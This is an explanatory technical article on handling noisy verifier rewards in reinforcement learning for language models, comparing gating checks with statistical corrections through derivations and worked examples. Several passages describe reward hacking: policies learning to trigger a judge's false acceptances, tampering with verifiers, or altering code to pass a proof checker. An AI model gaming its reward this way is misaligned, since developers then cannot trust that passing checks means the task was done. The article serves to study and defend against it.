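# Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning from verifiers: gating on trusted checks versus statistical filtering

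## How verifiers supply rewards, and what gating and filtering mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program called the verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers in an unexpected form and accept wrong ones that happen to satisfy the check. Because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, these mistakes can cause persistent errors in the model's answers.

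Gating and statistical filtering are competing approaches to noisy rewards. Gating counts a reward only if a separate, more trusted check allows it. Statistical filtering leaves the verifier's verdicts as they are and adjusts the rewards afterwards, either by correcting for a known error rate or by dropping or down-weighting rewards that look doubtful.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for the last stages of training a language model. The earlier standard, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored responses with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function, which in *Tulu 3* gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular. Its developers did not use neural reward models to train it on reasoning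 tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, where the trained model raises its reward without doing the intended task.

### From a prompt to a training signal

The model in training is the policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, split one round of RLVR into four steps. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, known as rollouts. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. A normalization then turns each reward into an advantage:

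$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. Last, the weights move by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient points in the direction that makes $y_i$ more likely. A rollout with a positive advantage gains probability, and one with a negative advantage loses it.

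This is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The full objective also clips large updates and penalizes drift from a reference model.

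In GRPO, every token (word or word fragment) in a response gets the same advantage (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). So a lucky guess and a sound derivation get equal credit if they end in the same answer. Advantages are also relative, so when all rollouts in a group get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. If each of $G$ rollouts passes with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, *VeriGate*, 2026). With eight rollouts, this happens about 10% of the time for a prompt that the policy solves one time in four, and 85% of the time for one that it solves one time in fifty. The policy therefore learns least from the hardest prompts, and some gates exist mainly to fix that.

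### Three kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, often from a marked box, and uses string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra to test whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. An execution-based check runs a program against unit tests or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. A model judge is a language model that reads the response and returns a verdict, usually with access to a reference answer. Judges can handle free-form answers that fixed rules cannot. A process reward model, which is related to the judge, scores the separate steps of a response.

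A reward can be wrong even when the checker is sound. Gupta and Joshi identify four sources of error: the reference answer or test suite may be wrong, the software may extract the wrong part of the response, the checker may grade it incorrectly, or the policy may have enough access to tamper with the verifier. Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a poor translation of the intended problem.

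### What counts as an error

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the designer wanted to reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines two indicators for each response, one for the final answer and one for the chain of thought, and the usual reward depends only on the answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer with a flawed derivation is already an error, but most studies judge only the final answer.

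With that target, a false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the two rates as

$$\rho_0 = P(r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho_1 = P(r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

where $r^*$ is the oracle reward, the one that a perfect verifier would give. A checker commits a false negative when it rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3. A judge commits a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution because the text opens with a promise to work step by step.

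The Youden index, $J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$, combines the two error rates. It equals the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.7$. At $J = 0$, a verifier's verdicts give no information about correctness. A verifier with negative $J$ accepts a larger share of incorrect responses than of correct ones, which is enough for training to make the model worse in the analysis of Rad and colleagues.

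$J$ does not capture the pattern of the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it does not otherwise depend on the prompt or the response. The standard way to simulate random errors is to flip each reward with a fixed probability, which keeps the error rates constant whatever the policy does. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. For example, Egashira and colleagues built some verifiers that rejected correct answers in English and others that accepted anything containing a chosen word. With systematic errors, the error rates can change during training because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that property.

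Gupta and Joshi call systematic false positives exploitable only if the policy can produce their trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A faulty entry in an answer key is systematic, since it belongs to one prompt, but unlike a judge that approves any confident opening, it offers the policy no general trick. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports an exploitable case in which the reward from a judge fine-tuned for verification diverged far from the oracle reward, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, after about 450 training iterations.

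### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. A perfect verifier gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.58$. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong rollouts, the mean rises to 0.375, the standard deviation rises to 0.484, and all three accepted rollouts get an advantage of 1.29.

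| Verdicts | The two correct rollouts | One wrong rollout | The other five wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73, +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| One false positive | +1.29, +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 each |
| One false negative | +2.65, −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| Two false negatives | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 each |

(These figures ignore $\epsilon$ and divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by $G-1$ gives values about 6% smaller.)

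The false positive raises the wrong rollout's advantage from −0.58 to +1.29 and lowers that of the correct ones from 1.73 to 1.29. The update now promotes the wrong rollout, which receives a third of the total upward push. With a false negative, the update discourages one correct rollout and promotes the other more strongly than before. If the verifier misses both correct rollouts, the group gives no signal.

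The table would be the same whether the false positive was random or exploitable. The difference appears only over many groups. Random false positives reward unrelated mistakes, so the updates they cause have little in common. But if the verifier accepted the rollout because of its opening phrase, the next group will contain more responses with that phrase, and so more false positives.

### Forms of gate

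A veto multiplies a noisy score $s$ by the result $c$ of a trusted check, so that the reward is $R = c \cdot s$ with $c$ either 0 or 1. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, apply one to problems that combine text and images. Their noisy score is the fraction of reasoning steps whose intermediate results match a reference solution, and it counts only if the final answer is correct:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}R_{\text{rule}}(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

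$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for a valid format, $R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the fraction of steps that match, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. A wrong final answer receives a reward of at most 0.10, regardless of how many steps match, while a correct one in valid format receives between 0.35 and about 1.21.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design with a different bonus, which measures how closely the gradient from a correct rollout resembles the gradient from an expert's solution. Rollouts that fail the verifier get no bonus. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that writes a critique and then picks the better of two responses. The method rewards the quality of the critique only when the pick is right, because rewarding good critiques with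 wrong conclusions invites reward hacking. A reward based only on whether the pick is right would be weak here, since a judge choosing between two responses is often right by luck.

In all three systems, the trusted check is the ordinary outcome label or answer checker. The veto protects against errors in the finer score, but not against errors in the check itself. To correct the false positive among the eight rollouts, a developer needs a second, better check, which only has to run on the three accepted rollouts. If it rejects only the incorrect one, the advantages return to 1.73 and −0.58.

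A fallback gate uses the noisy score only where the trusted check gives no signal. Agrawal and colleagues train on the answer checker's rewards whenever a group contains both passes and failures. If every rollout fails, they switch to a process reward model, and each token in step $j$ of rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the sum of the process reward model's scores for that step and all later ones, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all such sums in the group. Groups in which every rollout passes stay unchanged, since the policy already solves those prompts. The rule is vulnerable to checker errors. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, the group looks mixed, so the fallback stays off and the accepted rollout gets an advantage of 2.65.

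An appeal is a second check on rejected responses only. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model, also called TinyV, to a rule-based answer checker. The model examines only responses that the rules have rejected, so it can change a reward from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. It could not have removed the false positive in the example.

Vetoes and appeals trade one error for the other. Suppose the second check accepts a fraction $a$ of the wrong responses that reach it and a fraction $b$ of the correct ones. The rates then become:

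| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier alone | $\rho_0$ | $\rho_1$ |
| With a veto on accepted responses | $a\rho_0$ | $\rho_1 + (1-b)(1-\rho_1)$ |
| With an appeal | $\rho_0 + a(1-\rho_0)$ | $(1-b)\rho_1$ |

If a strict checker has $\rho_0 = 0.05$ and $\rho_1 = 0.40$, adding an appeal with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.90$ cuts false negatives from 40% to 4% and raises $J$ from 0.55 to 0.86. But it also nearly doubles false positives, from 5% to almost 10%. The tradeoff is worthwhile if those false positives are random, but it may not be if the policy can learn to trigger them.

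### Forms of filtering

Statistical filtering works from the estimated reliability of rewards, without checking each response anew. If the error rates are known, the simplest version is a correction. Cai and colleagues replace each reward $r$ by

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

which equals the oracle reward on average, provided that the errors are random and the rates are right. In the group of eight, the verifier accepted one of six wrong rollouts, so take $\rho_0 = 1/6$ and $\rho_1 = 0$. The three accepted rollouts then receive 1 each and the five rejected ones −0.2 each. The total is 2, exactly the number of correct rollouts. Yet the wrong rollout still has the same reward as the two correct ones, because the formula has no means of telling them apart. Its benefit appears only on average: over many groups, a wrong response receives 1 one time in six and −0.2 otherwise,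 which comes to zero.

GRPO would cancel even this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift and rescaling of the rewards. The advantages would again be 1.29 and −0.77. Cai and colleagues therefore pass their corrected values directly to the update, after the point where normalization would cancel the correction.

Dropping and down-weighting treat some rewards as more suspect than others. Both multiply the advantage $A_i$ by a weight $w_i$, which must be 0 or 1 for dropping but can be any value from 0 to 1 for down-weighting. The idea comes from supervised learning with wrong labels, where neural networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples first, so a large error suggests a wrong label. Cai and colleagues cite Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-error examples for each other, and MentorNet, in which one network learns weights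 for another's training examples. In RLVR, the weight might come from the policy's confidence or from how many rollouts agree on an answer.

A filter can also drop groups for lack of signal, regardless of whether their rewards are correct. In StructReward, Li and colleagues leave out groups whose rewards are nearly identical, to avoid unstable division by a tiny standard deviation.

### Two questions behind the words

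The terms "gate" and "filter" both conflate two properties of a remedy for noisy rewards: whether it adds independent information about the correctness of a particular response, and whether it applies a hard threshold or a graded weight. These properties can occur in any combination.

| | Hard threshold | Graded weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information about the response | Veto or appeal by a separate check | Weights from an external tool's check |
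| Reuses the noisy signal | Dropping responses below a confidence cut-off | Down-weighting by confidence |

*Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) uses the word "gate" in two senses within one reward. The model must repair a program's proof annotations so that a verifier named Verus accepts the program. The "safety gate" is a separate check that vetoes the reward, setting it to zero, if the model has changed the executable code, which Verus's acceptance alone would not reveal. The "format gate" is a graded weight that scales the reward by how many of the required reasoning sections are present, so it measures layout rather than correctness.

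A rule that gives a reward only if the policy's confidence exceeds 0.9 is filtering, though its hard cut-off makes it easy to mistake for a gate. If the policy has become confident in a trick that fools the verifier, the trick passes both the verifier and the cut-off.

Independence is also a matter of degree. A second judge that wrongly rewards the same phrases as the first adds little information. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading judge models whose errors overlapped so much that the panel gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

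Filtering may also need outside information, at least to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate $\rho_1$ during training by sending a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small model such as TinyV. Xu and colleagues use that model as a gate, sending it every rejection and overturning those where it finds the answer correct. Calibrating the filter takes a fraction of the calls, but the filter's weights do not identify which unsampled rejections were mistakes.

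## Theory: random errors and what statistical correction can restore

Consider a verifier that accepts 10% of incorrect responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct response then earns an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one earns 0.1. Training still favors correct responses, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, which is the verifier's Youden index. In general, a response with oracle reward $r^*$ earns on average

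$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = (1-\rho_1)\,r^* + \rho_0\,(1-r^*) = \rho_0 + J\,r^*$$

Random errors therefore add the constant $\rho_0$ to the average reward of every response and multiply the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect responses by $J$.

The constant has no effect on the average update. Write $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so making some likelier makes others less likely, and $g$ averages to zero over the policy's own rollouts. The expected update is then

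$$\mathbb{E}[r\,g] = \rho_0\,\mathbb{E}[g] + J\,\mathbb{E}[r^* g] = J\,\mathbb{E}[r^* g]$$

The last expectation is the gradient that a perfect verifier would give. As long as $J$ is positive, the noisy gradient on average points in the same direction but is shorter. Subtracting the group's mean reward keeps this direction and shortens the update by a further factor of $1 - 1/G$, as Cai and colleagues prove in an appendix. The derivation assumes that the errors are random. If acceptance depended on something about the response other than its correctness, such as its opening phrase, the average of $r\,g$ would not split up this way.

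### What the sign of J decides

Rad and colleagues extend this argument from one update to a whole training run. They model each response to a prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, each either correct or incorrect, and track $p$, the probability that the policy answers incorrectly. Their analysis is "mean-field", meaning it replaces the random rollouts with their average, as if groups were very large and steps very small.

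In the simplest case there is one correct and one incorrect way of answering, and a single number $z$ in the model sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average change in $z$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average advantage between incorrect and correct responses. Converting a change in $z$ into a change in $p$ brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$. The verifier accepts a share $q(p) = (1-\rho_1) - Jp$ of all rollouts, so the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(p)(1-q(p))}$. After GRPO divides by it, correct responses have an average advantage $J/\sigma(p)$ higher than incorrect ones. Putting these together gives

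$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, which leaves three regimes:

| Youden index | Change in $p$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $J > 0$ | Falls toward 0 | The policy learns |
| $J = 0$ | No tendency either way | Only chance moves the policy |
| $J < 0$ | Rises toward 1 | The policy unlearns what it knew |

Real groups are finite, so $p$ also fluctuates around this path by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. A policy that never answers a prompt correctly stays at $p = 1$ with any verifier, because it produces no correct rollouts to reinforce.

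When there are several correct and several incorrect ways to answer, the right-hand side is multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the policy is within each set. This factor changes the speed but not the sign. When $J$ is positive, the policy settles on whichever correct approach was most likely at the start. Its incorrect answers spread evenly over the incorrect approaches, which slows their decline.

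The decline can be hard to see in actual training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with overly lenient unit tests whose $J$ was still positive. It found no growth in false positives, but in two of three model families their share stayed flat instead of falling.

### Speed and destination

Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate": noise changes how quickly the policy approaches perfect accuracy but not whether it gets there. In their example, a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. (The formula they print for the ratio is inverted, but the example has it the right way round.)

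This rule is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, noise also changes the standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the full factor by which random errors shrink the gradient for a given prompt:

$$\alpha(p) = J\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma(p)}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the standard deviation under a perfect verifier. For the verifier with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the factor is:

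| Probability of a wrong answer, $p$ | Standard deviation, perfect verifier | Standard deviation, noisy verifier | Gradient relative to perfect verifier, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The slowdown is close to $J$ for prompts of medium difficulty and much worse for very easy and very hard ones. When a perfect verifier gives nearly every rollout the same reward, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the few exceptions. Random errors keep the standard deviation large, which removes most of this magnification.

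False negatives slow the last stretch of training most. With a perfect verifier, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. In a numerical solution of the equation for the same verifier, starting from $p = 0.75$, reaching 1% wrong answers takes about three times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 0.1% takes about nine times as many. The simple rule based on $J$ gives a factor of 1.4 in both cases.

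Two verifiers with the same $J$ can also train a policy at different speeds. Suppose one rejects 70% of correct responses and makes no false positives, while the other accepts 70% of incorrect responses and makes no false negatives, so both have $J = 0.3$. While the policy is mostly wrong, false positives inflate the standard deviation of the rewards more than false negatives do, so the verifier with only false negatives trains the policy faster. When 87% of responses are incorrect ($p = 0.87$), it is more than twice as fast. The order reverses once the policy answers correctly more than half the time. This fits the results of Rad and colleagues, who started from a weak policy and found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal $J$.

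The claim about where training ends up assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer with a fixed budget stops both runs after the same number of steps, and the slower one ends at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues stopped their own runs after two passes through the data, so their results do not show what accuracy training would eventually reach.

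A KL penalty changes the destination itself. It subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which is usually the policy before training. Leaving out the constant $\rho_0$, the objective under random errors is

$$J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = J\left(\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \frac{\beta}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Training on the noisy reward is thus like training on the oracle reward with a penalty of $\beta/J$, which is 43% larger than $\beta$ at $J = 0.7$. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the reference model is right 25% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$, a perfect verifier would raise the policy's accuracy to 71% and the noisy one to 57%. At $\beta = 0.1$, both would exceed 99%.

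For GRPO with standardized advantages, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training settles at a strictly lower success rate with noise than without it, though still above the reference model's. They conclude that longer training cannot recover the loss. This is compatible with "rate, not fate", which describes training with $\beta = 0$. Rad and colleagues also find that any positive $\beta$ stops the policy short of perfect accuracy. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which depends on $\beta$. Cai and colleagues train with $\beta = 0.001$, and at that value the calculation above gives no measurable difference. With such a small penalty, a lower final score is more likely due to running out of training steps.

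### The surrogate reward

Since random errors change the average reward in a simple way, a developer who knows the error rates can reverse the change. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, introduced this idea to reinforcement learning. They adapted it from a method that Natarajan and colleagues had published in 2013 for supervised learning with wrong labels. The method looks for a reward $a$ for accepted responses and a reward $b$ for rejected ones that make the average come out right:

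$$(1-\rho_1)\,a + \rho_1\,b = 1, \qquad \rho_0\,a + (1-\rho_0)\,b = 0$$

The solution is $a = (1-\rho_0)/J$ and $b = -\rho_0/J$. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, accepted responses receive 1.29 and rejected ones −0.14. A correct response then earns $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and an incorrect one earns $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$.

Wang and colleagues call the result a surrogate reward. For rewards with more than two levels, they use a matrix $C$ that gives the probability of observing each level for each true level, and they multiply the true reward levels by the inverse of $C$. They prove that Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it trains on surrogate rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the determinant of $C$ is $J$, so when $J = 0$ the matrix has no inverse and the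 method fails.

For rewards of 0 and 1, this is the correction $\hat r = (r - \rho_0)/J$ that Cai and colleagues apply to RLVR. They call it the backward correction and point out two weaknesses: it needs both error rates, and dividing by $J$ magnifies the noise when $J$ is small.

Their alternative, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the gradient of each response by a weight $w$:

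$$w = \begin{cases} \rho_1 & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ \rho_1 - 1 & \text{if the verifier rejects} \end{cases}$$

With $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an accepted response has a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one has −0.8. The weight of a correct response is on average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. That of an incorrect response is $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, or $-J$. So on average the method leaves correct responses alone and pushes incorrect ones down. Because $g$ averages to zero over all responses, pushing the incorrect ones down is equivalent to pushing the correct ones up:

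$$\mathbb{E}[w\,g] = -J\,\mathbb{E}[(1-r^*)\,g] = J\,\mathbb{E}[r^* g]$$

### The price in samples

A surrogate reward equals the true reward on average, but any single one is less reliable. Its variance is $\rho_1(1-\rho_1)/J^2$ for a correct response and $\rho_0(1-\rho_0)/J^2$ for an incorrect one. Both variances grow without limit as $J$ approaches zero.

The number of samples needed for training grows in the same way. Each rollout has a signal of size $J$, the average reward gap between correct and incorrect responses, and noise of size $\sigma$. Averaging over $n$ rollouts leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $J\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ stays about the same, matching the ratio of a perfect verifier takes $1/J^2$ times as many rollouts. The table shows this for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, where the true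 reward has a variance of 0.25.

| $\rho_0$, $\rho_1$ | $J$ | Surrogate reward if accepted | Surrogate reward if rejected | Variance of surrogate reward | Samples needed, $1/J^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 2 times |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.60 | −0.40 | 0.99 | 4 times |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 2.75 | 11 times |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 24.75 | 100 times |

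The number of samples needed grows by a larger factor for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, because the noise also raises $\sigma$ well above its value under a perfect verifier. When the policy is right 98% of the time, a verifier with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$ requires about 17 times as many samples as a perfect one, instead of twice as many. Wang and colleagues prove a matching bound for Q-learning, in which the number of samples that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to $1/\det(C)^2$.

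Correcting the reward by dividing it by $J$ enlarges the signal and the noise equally, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Only more rollouts or more accurate verdicts can improve it.

### What the corrections change

Both corrections are simpler than their derivations suggest. The backward one subtracts a constant from the noisy reward and divides by another. The forward weight equals the noisy reward minus a constant:

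$$w = r - (1-\rho_1)$$

The raw noisy reward already gives an expected gradient in the right direction, and subtracting a constant doesn't change that gradient. So with constant error rates, neither correction improves the expected direction of the update. The forward correction doesn't need $\rho_1$ to get the direction right, because any other constant would work as well. Cai and colleagues note in an appendix that adding a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, although in the main text they attribute the correct direction to the weights.

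GRPO's standardization therefore cancels the forward correction as well as the backward one, except for a slight effect from the tiny constant in the denominator of the advantage. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this numerically by shifting and rescaling the rewards of fixed groups of responses in four ways, and the resulting coefficients differed only by rounding error.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues tested a version that corrects the reward and then divides by the corrected reward's own standard deviation. Because of this cancellation, the version is algebraically the same as uncorrected GRPO. Yet in one comparison on grade-school math problems, it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. They take such a drop as evidence that correcting the mean alone does harm. Since the two updates are the same, the gap more likely reflects variation between runs.

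A correction has an effect only if it bypasses standardization. The table compares the coefficients that different methods assign in a group of eight rollouts, three of which the verifier accepts, again with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$.

| Method | Each accepted rollout | Each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward minus group mean | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| Backward correction minus group mean | +0.89 | −0.54 |
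| Forward correction, no baseline | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Any of these, after standardization | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | +1.61 | −0.97 |

The backward correction, with the mean subtracted, multiplies both coefficients by $1/J$. This is a change of step size, which a developer could also make by raising the learning rate. Cai and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that already divides updates by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so even the step size may change little. A uniform increase in the reward's gradient then matters mainly for its balance with the KL penalty. Here the correction does restore something, since it returns the effective penalty from $\beta/J$ to $\beta$. Multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ would do the same. (Cai and colleagues subtract the mean of the other seven rollouts instead of all eight, which makes both coefficients a seventh larger.)

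The forward correction changes the baseline that the update subtracts from each reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward, while the forward correction uses $1-\rho_1$, the share of responses that the verifier would accept from a policy that is always correct. Cai and colleagues therefore do not subtract the group mean from the forward weights, because doing so would turn the method back into ordinary training on noisy rewards.

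With a fixed baseline, groups in which all verdicts agree contribute to training. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, GRPO gives them no gradient, while the forward correction gives each a coefficient of −0.8 and makes them all less likely. The fixed baseline also increases variance while the policy is weak, because $1-\rho_1$ is far above the policy's actual acceptance rate. When the policy solves a quarter of its attempts, the average squared coefficient is 0.48, compared with 0.20 for a baseline equal to the true acceptance rate. This extra variance can offset the advantage of not dividing by $J$, but it shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy.

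Skipping standardization also reduces the relative weight of prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. GRPO favors these prompts because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which is smallest for them. An experiment that compares corrected training with ordinary GRPO therefore measures the combined effect of the correction and the removal of standardization. A fairer control would train on the uncorrected reward with the same baseline and no standardization.

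### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues keep the division but replace its denominator. They apply the backward correction, subtract the group mean, and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier would have produced. The variance of the corrected rewards contains both real differences in correctness and noise from the verifier's errors, so they subtract the noise:

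$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{m\,\rho_1(1-\rho_1) + (1-m)\,\rho_0(1-\rho_0)}{J^2}$$

Here $m$ is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the share of correct responses. For a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.407, of which 0.219 comes from errors and the remaining 0.188 is the variance of the true rewards. Dividing by $\sqrt{Z}$ restores the gradient's original size for each prompt by undoing the factor $\alpha(p)$. No single learning rate could do this, because the gradient must be multiplied by 1.5 for this prompt and by 4.2 for one that the policy solves 98% of the time.

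That result holds when the estimate of $Z$ is accurate, but eight rollouts is a small sample for estimating a variance. If the verifier accepts only one of eight, the estimate is 0.07 and the accepted rollout gets a coefficient of 4.9, compared with 2.6 in ordinary GRPO. This is risky on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 2% of the time, an accepted rollout has only a 14% chance of being correct, so the method would usually magnify a false positive. If the verifier accepts seven of eight, the estimate is −0.09, even though a variance cannot be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive number, which then determines the size of the update.

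### Estimating the error rates

The corrections assume that the developer knows the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing the reward for the same action many times and treating the most common value as true. This can work for a faulty sensor, whose errors vary between readings, but not for a deterministic answer checker, which returns the same verdict on the same response every time.

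El Mansouri and colleagues measure the rates before training. They set aside 20% of the problems, corrupt half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers in them, and count the verifier's mistakes on each half. To estimate $J$ within a relative error $\delta$, except with probability $\eta'$, they show that it is enough to have

$$m_{\min} \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\log\frac{4}{\eta'}$$

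examples of each kind. The factor $1/J^2$ appears again, so a worse verifier costs more to calibrate as well as more to train on. For 10% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,800 correct and 1,800 incorrect examples at $J = 0.7$, and about 9,700 of each at $J = 0.3$. The experiments used 747 of each, which guaranteed $J$ only to within 18% for one reward model and 24% for another.

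An error in the estimate of $J$ matters little in a mean-centred update, because it only rescales the gradient. A bigger concern is that the calibration examples may not resemble what the policy will write. For example, a correct solution with one altered number may be easier to reject than a mistake the policy makes on its own. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that calibration needs ground-truth labels, which some tasks lack, and that false acceptances become more common as the policy learns to satisfy partial checks. Error rates estimated before training can then be out of date, and estimates made during training may also be unreliable.

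For their running estimate of the false negative rate, Cai and colleagues send each rejected response to the judge model TinyV with probability 0.1. Dividing the number of rejections that it overturns by 0.1 gives $\widehat{FN}$, an estimate of the number of false negatives in the whole batch. The estimated rate is

$$\hat\rho_1 = \frac{\widehat{FN}}{\widehat{FN} + N_{\text{acc}}}$$

where $N_{\text{acc}}$ is the number of responses that the checker accepted. (The full formula also has two tiny constants that prevent division by zero.) The denominator estimates how many responses in the batch are correct: the ones that the checker accepted plus the ones that it wrongly rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 rollouts and rejects 624. About 62 of the rejections go to the judge. If it overturns 10, the batch contains an estimated 100 false negatives, and $\hat\rho_1 = 100/500 = 0.2$.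 This version of the formula comes from the paper's appendix. The one in the main text leaves the accepted responses out of the denominator and would give an impossible rate of 10.

Because 10 overturned rejections are a small sample, Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate by combining 90% of the previous value with 10% of the new one.

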